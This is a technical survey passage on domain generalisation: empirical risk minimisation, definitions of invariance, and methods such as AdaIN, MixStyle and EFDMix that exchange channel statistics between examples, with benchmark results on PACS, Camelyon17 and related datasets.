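# Exchanging and constraining features across domains for domain generalisation

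## Why models fail on unseen domains and what invariance is meant to fix

Domain generalisation means training a model on labelled data from several sources so that it works on a source it has never seen. Each source, such as one hospital, one camera or one style of drawing, is called a *domain*. The *source domains* supply the training data, and researchers keep back the *held-out domain* for testing. Training uses nothing from the held-out domain, not even unlabelled images. In domain adaptation, by contrast, the developer has unlabelled examples from the place of deployment and can tune the model to them.

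Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, trace domain generalisation to a 2011 medical problem of automatically sorting cells in patients' blood samples. A classifier trained on past patients did not generalise to new ones, and collecting each new patient's data in advance was impractical. They also cite an early example of this failure in computer vision, where a person classifier's accuracy fell from 99.6% on its own dataset to 11.8% on another.

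Large pretrained models have narrowed such gaps but not closed them. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on the features of two pathology foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of tissue images. Balanced accuracy was 3.5 to 7.2 points lower at a different hospital than at the training hospital, depending on the model and the cancer. A possible reason is that the features also encode where a sample came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a robustness benchmark for prostate cancer diagnosis, cites an evaluation of ten pathology models by De Jong and colleagues. For all but one model, a sample's medical centre could be predicted from its features with 93–99% accuracy, and the classification errors came from confounders within the same centre. A classifier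 built on such features can rely on the laboratory's staining or scanner as well as on the disease.

### The task and the baseline

Suppose there are K source domains, and write X for an input, Y for its label and D for the domain it came from. The network has two parts. A *feature extractor* g turns the input into a vector or map of activations, Z = g(X), called the features or the representation. A *classifier* f turns the features into a prediction, f(Z). With a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is, and n_k examples in domain k, the ordinary way to train is

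$$\min_{f,g}\; L(f,g) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell\big(f(g(x_i^k)),\,y_i^k\big).$$

This is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the baseline for every method discussed here. When the domains are of equal size, its objective is the average loss over the pooled source data. ERM uses the domain labels only to average the losses across domains. In DomainBed, the testbed introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialised methods.

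Nothing in the ERM objective favours one predictive feature over another if both lower the training loss. A feature is *stable* if its relation to the label holds in every domain, and *spurious* if that relation changes from domain to domain. ERM will use a spurious feature that predicts well in the source domains.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a small problem that isolates this failure. They took handwritten digits and gave each image a binary label according to whether the digit was low (0–4) or high (5–9), then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green according to the final label, again with some random flips, and changed the rate of those flips between domains. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the problem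 to two bits, shape and colour, with equally many examples of each label. Their balanced version is the one to keep in mind:

| | Source domain 1 | Source domain 2 | Held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with label | 90% | 80% | 10% |

A rule that uses only colour is 85% accurate on the pooled source data (the average of 90% and 80%) but 10% accurate on the held-out domain. A rule that uses only shape is 75% accurate on every domain, so the colour rule is ten points more accurate on the training data.

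When a model has access to both bits, the best decision on the source data follows colour in every case, and shape only raises or lowers the model's confidence. When shape and colour point to the same label, that label is correct with probability 0.75 × 0.85 / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15), or about 94%. When they conflict, colour is correct with probability 0.25 × 0.85 / (0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15), or about 65%. Kamath and colleagues also find that ERM with a squared loss makes the same decisions as the colour rule, so it is wrong 90% of the time once the correlation has flipped.

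Real networks come close to this. An ERM network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on the coloured images reached 87.4% on the source domains and 17.1% on the held-out one. On greyscale copies, without the colour cue, ERM scored 73.5% and 73.0% respectively, which shows that the stable feature could be learned. More data of the same kind would not help, because the colour rule predicts better than the stable feature on the source domains.

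The only sign in the training data that colour is unstable is that it agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other. If the rate were 85% in both, nothing in the data would mark colour as unstable, and it would look like the more reliable of the two features. Pooling the domains also hides the difference. To do better than ERM here, a method has to use the difference between domains or outside knowledge that colour does not matter.

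### Two ways to act on the features

*Exchange methods* bring in that knowledge by altering the features. They take the features z_i of one example, replace or blend part of them with the corresponding part of another example's features z_j, and keep the original label:

$$\min_{f,g}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\tilde z_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \tilde z_i = T(z_i, z_j).$$

Here N is the number of training examples and T is the swapping or mixing operation. Many methods also add the loss on the unaltered features. The formula has no term for invariance, but it encourages invariance indirectly, because the classifier gains nothing by relying on part of the features if that part changes at random while the label stays the same.

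In the coloured digits, the effect of T depends on which feature it swaps and where the replacement comes from. If T swaps the colours of randomly paired images, colour agrees with the label half the time, and shape is the only signal left. If T pairs only images with the same label, the new colour still agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the partner's domain, so the model can still use colour as a shortcut. If T swaps shapes and leaves the colours alone, training would remove the stable feature, shape, and keep the spurious one, colour.

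*Enforcement methods* leave the features as they are and change the objective:

$$\min_{f,g}\; L(f,g) + \lambda\,\Omega(f,g).$$

The term Ω measures disagreement between the source domains and is zero when they agree by the method's chosen measure. Its coefficient λ is the *penalty weight*. At λ = 0 the method is ERM, and increasing λ gives agreement more weight relative to training accuracy. The pathology method of Vardi and colleagues is a current example. Their Ω is the distance between the features of two source hospitals, computed class by class and averaged over all six pairs of the four training hospitals. They set λ to 1.5 throughout. Computing such a penalty requires knowing which domain each example came from, whereas some exchange methods don't need that information.

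The literature seldom discusses the two families together. Zhou and colleagues put mixing feature statistics under data augmentation, in a subgroup called feature-based augmentation, and matching distributions in a separate category, domain alignment. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) divides the field similarly, with feature mixing under "data manipulation" and most penalties under "domain-invariant representation learning". Later papers keep this division, as the title of *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (2024) illustrates. The division obscures that both families aim for a predictor that does not depend on whatever varies between domains.

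### Three meanings of invariance

"Domain-invariant" can mean at least three different things, and they do not pick out the same features.

*Marginal invariance* requires the features to have the same distribution in every domain, whatever the labels:

P(Z | D = i) = P(Z | D = j) for all domains i and j.

*Conditional invariance* requires this within each class. Tumour patches from two hospitals should have the same feature distribution, and so should healthy patches:

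P(Z | Y, D = i) = P(Z | Y, D = j).

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, put it equivalently as Z being independent of D given Y, which means that once the class is known, the features carry no further information about the domain.

*Predictor invariance* turns the conditional round. A given feature value should mean the same thing for the label wherever it occurs:

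P(Y | Z, D = i) = P(Y | Z, D = j).

Arjovsky and colleagues state invariance as a property of the classifier: a single f is the best possible classifier on top of Z in every domain. For the usual losses, this means that the expected label given Z is equal across domains at the feature values they share. With binary labels, this is the same as the formula above.

The coloured digits example shows how these definitions differ. For each choice of what the extractor keeps, the table below shows whether the invariance holds between the two source domains and the accuracy of the best classifier trained on them.

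| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional | Predictor | Source accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | holds | holds | holds | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | holds | fails | fails | 85% | 10% |
| Shape and colour | fails | fails | fails | 85% | 10% |
| Nothing (a constant) | holds | holds | holds | 50% | 50% |

As the row for colour shows, colour passes the marginal test perfectly, because the balanced labels make half the images in each domain red and half green. A marginal penalty can even push the network to discard shape and keep colour. When the network represents both features, they agree in 70% of images in one source domain and 65% in the other, and this small mismatch increases the penalty. Discarding shape removes the mismatch without reducing training accuracy. Conditional and predictor invariance, by contrast, both rule colour out.

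As the last row shows, a constant satisfies every definition of invariance here but predicts nothing, so no method enforces invariance alone. The classification loss has to keep the useful features while the penalty removes the unstable ones.

Choosing between the definitions is harder when label proportions differ across domains. Conditional invariance implies the other two by Bayes' rule when P(Y) is the same in every domain, but not necessarily when P(Y) varies. Suppose that 80% of the images in one domain and 50% in another are labelled "high", and that shape agrees with the label 75% of the time within each class in both domains. Among images whose shape looks high, the share labelled high is then about 92% in the first domain and 75% in the second. Shape therefore satisfies conditional invariance but violates predictor invariance, even though nothing about the digits has changed. The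 same effect would occur if one hospital received a higher proportion of cancer cases than others.

The two criteria can also conflict in the opposite direction. Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example in which a cause X₁ varies more widely in some domains than in others, but the best prediction of Y from X₁ is always X₁ itself. Predictor invariance keeps this feature, whereas a penalty on marginal distributions would push the model to remove it because its spread changes.

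Whichever definition a method adopts, it can check agreement only among the source domains. It must assume that the agreement extends to the held-out domain, and Zhou and colleagues note that aligning the sources guarantees nothing about an unseen shift. Domain adaptation theory offers firmer bounds because the developer can measure the distance to the target in that setting.

### How researchers test these methods

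The standard procedure is *leave-one-domain-out* testing. PACS, a common benchmark, has four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A researcher trains a model on three of them, tests it on the fourth without further adjustment, and repeats this with a new model each time until every domain has been the test domain once. Researchers usually report the mean of the four accuracies for each method.

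Average accuracy across domains can hide low accuracy on one of them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, fine-tuned a standard pretrained network on PACS with ERM and obtained 97.4% on photos, 86.1% on art, 80.4% on cartoons and 77.1% on sketches. The average is 85.3%, but the *worst-domain accuracy*, the lowest of the four, is 77.1%. A method that gained two points on photos and lost one on sketches would raise the average and lower the worst case. Someone deploying a model in an unknown hospital has reason to care more about the worst case, though papers do not all define "worst domain" the same way.

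Two further difficulties affect how far any such number can be trusted. One is *model selection*, the choice of hyperparameters and of which checkpoint to keep. In ordinary supervised learning, researchers make this choice using a validation set, but the rules of domain generalisation forbid a validation set that resembles the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method without a stated selection rule as incomplete.

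Pretraining also affects accuracy on unseen domains. Yu and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only its last layer. This gave 97.7% accuracy on PACS photos, slightly better than fine-tuning the whole network, but only 45.9% on sketches. The network had already learned from labelled ImageNet photographs during pretraining, so its high accuracy on held-out photos may owe little to the source domains. The issue has grown as methods have changed. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label images pixel by pixel, reports that recent work aims mainly to preserve what a pretrained model has already learned.

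Five datasets recur in the evidence. Yu and colleagues describe PACS, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. The other two, Camelyon17 and FMoW, are the versions that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prepared for *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts that arise in practice.

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 images in 7 object classes | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch |
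| TerraIncognita | 24,788 wildlife photos in 10 classes | 4 camera locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 images in 345 object classes | 6 styles, from real photos to quick drawings |
| Camelyon17 | 455,954 lymph-node tissue patches, tumour or not | 5 hospitals |
| FMoW | 523,846 satellite images in 62 land-use classes | year and world region |

FMoW is a hybrid benchmark in which the test images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions. The score is the accuracy in the region where the model does worst. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model correctly classifies 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

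Unlike all of these, the coloured digits change the relation between image and label across domains, and reverse it at test time. In most image benchmarks, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label a given image should have. A method can therefore do well on the coloured digits and still help little when the shift is a new scanner or camera.

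## Exchanging channel statistics between examples

One simple way to exchange features between examples is to swap their *channel statistics*. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel holds one number per position, which measures how strongly a learned pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, appears there. A channel's statistics are the mean and standard deviation of its numbers over all positions. They measure how strongly the pattern appears on average and how much that strength varies across the image, but not where the pattern appears.

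The idea comes from style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. Researchers found that replacing the channel statistics changes an image's colours and general look but leaves its objects recognisable. Photos, cartoons and sketches differ mainly in look. If the statistics carry the domain and the spatial pattern carries the label, swapping the statistics at random keeps the original label correct and stops a network from relying on them to predict it.

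### Instance normalisation and AdaIN

Write z for one channel with H × W positions. Its statistics are

$$\mu(z)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} z_{h,w},\qquad \sigma(z)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\big(z_{h,w}-\mu(z)\big)^2}.$$

*Instance normalisation* subtracts the mean and divides by the deviation, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β that are the same for every image:

$$\mathrm{IN}(z)=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+\beta.$$

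This erases each image's own statistics. *Adaptive instance normalisation* (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie introduced in 2017 for style transfer, puts the statistics of a second image z′ in place of the learned numbers:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(z,z')=\sigma(z')\,\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+\mu(z').$$

Suppose a channel has four positions with the values 1, 3, 1, 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalising gives −1, 1, −1, 1. If the same channel in the second image has mean 10 and standard deviation 4, multiplying by 4 and adding 10 gives 6, 14, 6, 14. The high values are still in the second and fourth positions, and only the overall level and contrast have changed.

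Because AdaIN multiplies each channel by a positive number and adds a constant, it also preserves the correlation between any two channels across positions. The swap therefore leaves unchanged any part of an image's style that lies in those correlations. In *CrossNorm and SelfNorm for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the mean and variance because they take little computation, without assuming that they capture all of style.

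### Full swaps: permuted AdaIN and CrossNorm

Style transfer needs a decoder to turn the altered features back into a picture, but a classifier can pass them straight to its next layer. *Permuted AdaIN* (Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, 2020) applies AdaIN in this way during training. It shuffles the examples in a batch and gives each one the channel statistics of the example that takes its place in the shuffled order, while each example keeps its own label.

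They tested the effect of such a swap in an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. The reconstructed image took on the second image's colours and overall appearance but kept the fine detail of the first.

Permuted AdaIN follows every convolutional layer, and each layer swaps statistics independently with probability 0.01. (The paper's displayed formula assigns this probability to leaving the features unaltered, but its text and experiments use it for the swap.) A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, has 17 such layers on its main path, so roughly one training pass in six contains a swap. The next step is batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using the statistics of the whole batch. It does not undo the swap, because shuffling statistics between examples leaves the batch-wide mean and deviation unchanged.

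On PACS with a ResNet-18, Nuriel and colleagues report 82.5% average accuracy, against 79.7% for a baseline taken from earlier work. Accuracy rose most on sketches, the hardest domain, from 70.2% to 75.1%. The statistics have to come from real images. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, was 57.3%, against 76.1% for ordinary training.

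CrossNorm, the method of Tang and colleagues, makes the same exchange in both directions at once. For channels A and B,

$$A\to\sigma_B\,\frac{A-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}+\mu_B,\qquad B\to\sigma_A\,\frac{B-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}+\mu_A.$$

In the two-image mode, A and B are the same channel in two images, while in the one-image mode they are two different channels of a single image. A cropping option computes the statistics over a random square of the channel, which gives a wider range of values because brightness and contrast vary across an image.

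Tang and colleagues tested CrossNorm on labelling street scenes pixel by pixel. They trained on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested on Cityscapes, which contains real photographs. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions with mean intersection over union (mIoU). CrossNorm raised mIoU from 21.4 to 32.0 on the real photographs and lowered it from 63.7 to 61.2 on the game images. An earlier method that restyles the training images with outside pictures reached a similar 32.7 on the photographs but only 49.0 on the game images, so exchanging statistics among the training images lost much less accuracy on the source domain.

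### MixStyle

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, blend the two sets of statistics where the earlier methods replace one with the other. A MixStyle module sits between two blocks of a network and does the following on each training pass:

1. With probability 0.5 it passes the whole batch on unaltered. Otherwise it continues.
2. It computes the mean and deviation of every channel in every example, and blocks gradients through these numbers, so that training treats them as constants.
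3. It forms a *reference batch*, which gives each example a partner. Without domain labels, this is a random shuffle of the batch. With them, half the batch comes from one domain and half from another, and each example gets a partner from the other half.
4. It draws a weight w for each example from the distribution Beta(0.1, 0.1).
5. It normalises each channel and applies the mixed statistics:

$$\tilde z=\big[w\,\sigma(z)+(1-w)\,\sigma(z')\big]\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+w\,\mu(z)+(1-w)\,\mu(z').$$

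In the worked example, a weight of w = 0.75 on the original statistics gives a deviation of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 and a mean of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. The channel becomes 2.25, 5.75, 2.25, 5.75. The formula reduces to AdaIN at w = 0 and leaves the channel unchanged at w = 1.

A weight like 0.75 is uncommon in practice, because about 81% of draws from Beta(0.1, 0.1) fall within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. MixStyle therefore usually swaps the statistics almost fully or barely changes them, which may be why mixing and full replacement perform similarly. On PACS, mixing scored 82.8% and full replacement 82.1%, with standard deviations of about half a point.

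At test time the module is off. The deployed network is the original one, with no extra parameters or computation.

In *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, an extended version of the first paper, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) block the gradients through both examples' statistics so that training cannot erase the effect of the augmentation. Permuted AdaIN blocks them only for the partner's statistics. Nuriel and colleagues obtained 77.8% on CIFAR-100 with this choice, but 75.1% when they blocked both, which is worse than no swapping. MixStyle still improves results on PACS with both blocked. The experiments differ in dataset, layers and swap rate, so they do not show which choice is better in general.

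### Why the regularisation is implicit

None of these three methods adds a term to the loss. The network minimises the ordinary classification loss, and on some passes the features have another example's statistics. The effect is still that of a penalty. Suppose that one layer exchanges statistics with probability p. Write L for the loss on unaltered features and L_swap for the average loss after an exchange. Training then minimises

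$$(1-p)\,L+p\,L_{\text{swap}}=L+p\,\big(L_{\text{swap}}-L\big).$$

This has the form of the enforcement objective, L + λΩ, with the probability p as the penalty weight λ and the extra loss caused by the exchange as Ω. The extra loss is zero when the predictions do not depend on the exchanged statistics. The regularisation is implicit because this term arises from averaging over altered and unaltered passes and is never computed separately.

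Exchanging channel statistics implicitly penalises any use of them, even one that would be equally valid in every domain, whereas an explicit penalty compares domains and penalises whatever differs between them. If the brightness of a tissue region were a reliable sign of disease at every hospital, swapping statistics would still discourage the network from using it. These methods therefore depend on outside knowledge that the statistics do not matter for the label.

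The strength of the penalty depends on both the exchange probability p and the number of layers where exchanges happen. With permuted AdaIN at every layer, accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet peaked at a probability of 0.01 and fell below 75% on both once the probability exceeded 0.1. MixStyle uses a far higher probability, 0.5, but at only two or three points in the network, all before the last block.

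### MixStyle's own tests

The main test used PACS and a ResNet-18, with MixStyle after the first three of the network's four blocks. Leave-one-domain-out testing gave Zhou and colleagues these accuracies in per cent:

| | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.0 | 75.9 | 96.0 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| MixStyle, random shuffle | 82.3 | 79.0 | 96.3 | 73.8 | 82.8 |
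| MixStyle, domain labels | 84.1 | 78.8 | 96.1 | 75.9 | 83.7 |

With domain labels, MixStyle raised accuracy on sketches, the worst domain, by 6.7 points and average accuracy by 4.2 points. The average was only 80.4% when both partners came from the same domain. The gain grows with the difference between partners, which fits the claim that the benefit comes from exposure to other domains' statistics. General-purpose regularisers did not produce this gain. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, scored 78.5%, and DropBlock, which deletes regions of the feature map, scored 79.2%. MixStyle did not reduce performance on the source domains, where accuracy on fresh images stayed at about 99.5%.

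The gain was larger when labels were scarce. With ten labelled images per class in each source domain, Zhou and colleagues report that the PACS average rose from 63.4% to 69.7%.

Person re-identification means finding the same person in images from different cameras. Zhou and colleagues trained on one dataset, Market1501, and tested on another, Duke, then reversed the two. They measured mean average precision, which is high when the correct matches rank near the top. With a ResNet-50 and random shuffling, it rose from 19.3 to 23.8 on Duke and from 20.4 to 24.1 on Market1501. Random erasing, a standard augmentation in this field, lowered the Duke score from 19.3 to 14.3.

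They also tried MixStyle in reinforcement learning, on the video game Coinrun. An agent trained on 500 levels and then played new levels of the highest difficulty. MixStyle raised its test performance and made results vary less between runs, though the paper shows this in curves without numbers. MixStyle also improved a stronger method built for generalisation in games.

The gain was small on Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects in four domains. Average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 65.5%, entirely because clip art rose from 49.4% to 53.4%. The other three domains each lost a few tenths of a point. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Office-Home's domains differ more in viewpoint than in style, and changing a channel's mean and standard deviation cannot reproduce a change of viewpoint.

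One weakness of these tests is model selection. Zhou's group used three blocks for PACS and two for re-identification, the positions that scored best in their own comparison, which reports accuracy on the held-out data. They acknowledge that the right layers for a new task are unclear in advance. The published gains may therefore be somewhat higher than a developer would get by choosing the layers from source data alone.

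### Where channel statistics carry the label

The comparison of positions is also the best test of the main assumption, that channel statistics carry the domain and not the label. Zhou and colleagues inserted MixStyle after different combinations of the four blocks:

| MixStyle after blocks | PACS, average accuracy (%) | Re-identification, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.5 | 19.3 |
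| 1 | 80.1 | 22.6 |
| 1, 2 | 81.6 | 23.8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 82.8 | 22.0 |
| 2, 3 | 81.7 | 20.6 |
| 1, 4 | 76.3 | 11.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 75.6 | 10.2 |

Applying MixStyle to the last block as well cuts PACS accuracy from 82.8% to 75.6%, almost four points below the network without MixStyle. On re-identification, it more than halves the score.

This happens because, after the last block, a ResNet averages each channel over all positions and gives the classifier only those averages. In the worked example, the fully swapped values 6, 14, 6, 14 average to 10, which is the partner's mean. The classifier therefore receives only the partner's features but the original image's label, which is wrong unless the two images belong to the same class. When the swap comes after an earlier block, more convolutions process the spatial pattern before the averaging, so the network can still recover the class.

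Plots of the statistics are consistent with this. Images cluster by domain in the first three blocks and by class in the fourth. The assumption therefore applies only to particular layers of a particular network, and even there it holds only approximately. Statistics that cluster by domain may also carry some information about the class.

On CIFAR-100, Nuriel and colleagues found that Permuted AdaIN reached 78.1% accuracy when it swapped statistics in the last two blocks, while swapping only in the first or second block gave no gain over 76.1%. This seems to contradict the ablation, but the swap is rare and happens before the ResNet adds the block's input back to its output, so information about the original image still gets through. The test images also came from the same distribution as the training images. An occasional swap deep in the network may improve ordinary accuracy by adding noise,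 without helping to remove domain information.

### Exchanging more than a mean and a deviation

Statistics mixed from two source images always lie between the originals, which limits MixStyle when a new domain looks unlike any source. In *Test-Time Style Shifting*, Park, Han and colleagues (2023) plot the channel statistics of PACS and find that sketches lie far from the other three domains. Several later methods widen the range of statistics or exchange more of the distribution.

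DSU, published in 2022, changes an image's channel statistics without pairing it with another image. It treats the mean and standard deviation of each channel as uncertain, fits a Gaussian distribution to each and draws new values from it. These values can fall outside the range between those of two existing images. A later method, CSU, adds noise that is correlated between channels, since channels tend to vary together.

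EFDMix, also from 2022, exchanges the whole distribution of a channel's values. It sorts the values of both examples and matches them by rank. If the original channel is 1, 3, 2, 6 and the partner's is 20, 5, 5, 10, a full exchange gives 5, 10, 5, 20, with the partner's smallest value where the original had its smallest, and so on. AdaIN would give about 3.5, 10, 6.7, 19.8, which has the partner's mean and deviation but keeps the original's relative spacing. EFDMix then blends each original value with the partner's value of the same rank, so a weight of 0.75 on the original gives 2, 4.75, 2.75, 9.5.

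A full exchange of this kind leaves only the partner's numbers in the output, so no gradient would reach the original features. Park and colleagues describe a fix that adds the original features to the output and subtracts a copy with its gradient blocked. The two terms cancel, but the gradient still flows through the original features.

Park and colleagues move the exchange to test time. They measure how far a test image's statistics lie from the average statistics of each source domain. If the distance exceeds a threshold, they use AdaIN to replace the image's statistics with the average statistics of the nearest source domain before the network classifies it. During training, they also transfer statistics between examples from different domains so that every class appears in the style of every source domain. Otherwise, a test image might combine a familiar style with a class that never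 appeared in that style during training.

Medical images put more strain on the assumption. Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, classify brain scans as normal, mildly impaired or Alzheimer's disease. They add two further statistics to MixStyle. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. Writing u for the normalised channel, z̃ for the MixStyle output and σ̃, s̃ and k̃ for the mixed deviation, skewness and kurtosis, the two versions are

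$$z_1=\tilde z+0.3\,\tilde s\,u^3\,\tilde\sigma,\qquad z_2=z_1+0.1\,\tilde k\,u^4\,\tilde\sigma.$$

The added terms push the channel towards a more lopsided or heavier-tailed shape without matching the mixed values exactly. They trained on one American cohort of 4,647 people and tested on three others. The scores below are macro-F1, an average over the three diagnoses that balances missed cases against false alarms, for three training runs:

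| Test cohort | Baseline | MixStyle | With skewness | With skewness and kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.508 | 0.476 | 0.519 | 0.508 |
| AIBL | 0.575 | 0.538 | 0.629 | 0.560 |
| OASIS-3 | 0.534 | 0.518 | 0.540 | 0.538 |

Plain MixStyle was worse than the baseline on all three cohorts. All the partners came from a single cohort, the setting in which MixStyle gained least on PACS. Batool and colleagues also note that random mixing can distort features relevant to the disease. With skewness added, MixStyle beat the baseline on every cohort over ten runs, and the difference was statistically significant on ADNI and AIBL after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding kurtosis as well gave no significant gain over the baseline on any cohort.

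It is less clear that skewness itself caused the improvement, because the comparison changes the amount of mixing along with the statistics. The skewness version mixed on 90% of passes with weights from Beta(0.7, 0.7), whereas plain MixStyle kept its usual 50% and Beta(0.1, 0.1). Position mattered here too, as moving the skewness version from the second layer to the third lowered the score from 0.629 to 0.537 on AIBL and from 0.540 to 0.476 on OASIS-3, although it raised the score slightly on ADNI.

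### Images with several labels

A single mean per channel averages over everything in an image. If an aerial photograph of a harbour shows ships, water and pavement, a global swap can give the ships the statistics of another image's water. *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Almouradi and Aptoula, 2026) therefore computes separate statistics for each label.

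The method first estimates an attention map for each label, showing where in the image the evidence for that label lies. It computes a mean and deviation for each label, weighted by the label's map, and mixes them with the same label's statistics from an image in another domain, drawing a separate mixing weight w for each label. It then recombines the results according to the maps. One version takes the maps from the classifier's gradients. Another learns them and adds a loss term that discourages the maps of different labels from overlapping, which gives it an explicit penalty as well as the implicit one.

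The experiments combined three aerial datasets with six shared labels and held out each in turn. Mean average precision, averaged over the three, was 66.5% for ERM, 69.5% for MixStyle, 69.0% for EFDMix and 71.0% for label-by-label MixStyle. The best label-by-label version, based on EFDMix, reached 71.5%. On the hardest held-out dataset, ERM scored 50.1%, MixStyle 53.2% and label-by-label MixStyle 57.3%. The problem with global swaps is clearest for ships, a rare label. On one dataset, MixStyle lowered average precision for ships from 32.4% to 27.4%, and the label-by-label version raised it to 43.4%.

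Two details weaken the comparison. First, Almouradi and Aptoula tuned some label-by-label versions by hand after the automatic search, to make the exchange more aggressive. Second, the parts of the method contribute unequally. On one held-out dataset, removing the attention maps lowered performance by 2.6 points. Using one weight for all labels lowered it by 0.8, and dropping the rule that partners must share a label lowered it by 0.6, both well within the variation between runs. The small effect of label matching is unsurprising, given that pairing coloured digits with the same label left the colour shortcut in place. Matching labels makes the altered features more realistic but also preserves more of the link between statistics and class.

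### Vision transformers and CLIP

Almost all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. A vision transformer represents an image as patch vectors and exchanges information between all of them from the first block on. The AdaIN formula still applies, with patches in place of positions, but recent evidence on whether the resulting means and standard deviations separate domain from label is indirect.

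Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, used AdaIN to restyle training images with paintings before training began. They trained on images from Grand Theft Auto V and tested on three sets of real street photographs. Average mIoU, in per cent, for two networks was:

| Training images | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S (vision transformer) |
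|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Random colour changes | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Restyled with paintings, plus colour changes | 40.7 | 40.0 |

The transformer started higher than the ResNet and gained less overall, but restyling added more to it beyond the effect of colour changes alone: about 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the ResNet. A transformer can therefore benefit from training on varied styles. However, a separate convolutional network computed and exchanged the statistics, and the transformer received only the finished images, so the result does not show that a transformer's own channel statistics can be swapped safely.

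The same experiments tested where to take the new statistics from. With a ResNet-18, restyling with 10,000 paintings raised the average from 23.1 to 32.5. A large pool of styles helped more than using the same 15 repeatedly, and paintings worked better than styles taken from the game images. MixStyle and permuted AdaIN can take statistics only from the training images, which may limit them when the source domains look alike.

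CLIP-type models, which learn from images paired with captions, raise a further doubt. A caption may mention style as well as content, as in "a sketch of a dog", so training encourages the model to keep style information in its final features. Style and class could then share channels at more depths than in a ResNet trained only on class labels. Almouradi and Aptoula note that such models increasingly dominate work on images with several labels, and they leave both transformers and large pretrained models to future work. Repeating MixStyle's layer ablation block by block in a transformer would test directly where style and class share channels. In a transformer that averages its patch vectors before classifying, a full swap after the last block would fail as it does in a ResNet, because the classifier would again receive the partner's average.

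## Exchanging learned feature components between domains

MixStyle and similar methods exchange channel statistics in every image, relying on prior knowledge that these statistics do not matter for the label. Other methods try to learn which part of a feature belongs to the domain and exchange only that part. If they split the feature correctly, they can make more drastic exchanges without removing the evidence for the label, but a wrong split either leaves the domain shortcut in place or swaps out that evidence.

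### SagNet

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias*, still treat channel statistics as style, but they also train the network so that those statistics no longer predict the class. Their method, SagNet, splits a convolutional network into a feature extractor, made up of the early stages, and a *content network*, made up of the later stages, which makes the final prediction. A separate *style network*, built like the content network, is used only during training.

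Each image, with features z, gets a random partner from the batch, with features z′. The content network receives a style-randomised version, SR(z, z′), which keeps the spatial pattern of z and blends the statistics of the two images. The formula is MixStyle's, with the weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The style network receives the reverse, a content-randomised version:

$$\mathrm{CR}(z,z')=\sigma(z)\,\frac{z'-\mu(z')}{\sigma(z')}+\mu(z).$$

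This is AdaIN with the roles of the two images swapped. If the original image's channel is 1, 3, 1, 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a partner channel of 14, 14, 6, 6 becomes 3, 3, 1, 1. The result keeps only the statistics of the original image, but the style network has to predict that image's label y, which it can do only if the statistics carry information about the class.

Write G_c and G_s for the content and style networks, C for the number of classes and ℓ for cross-entropy. The three losses are

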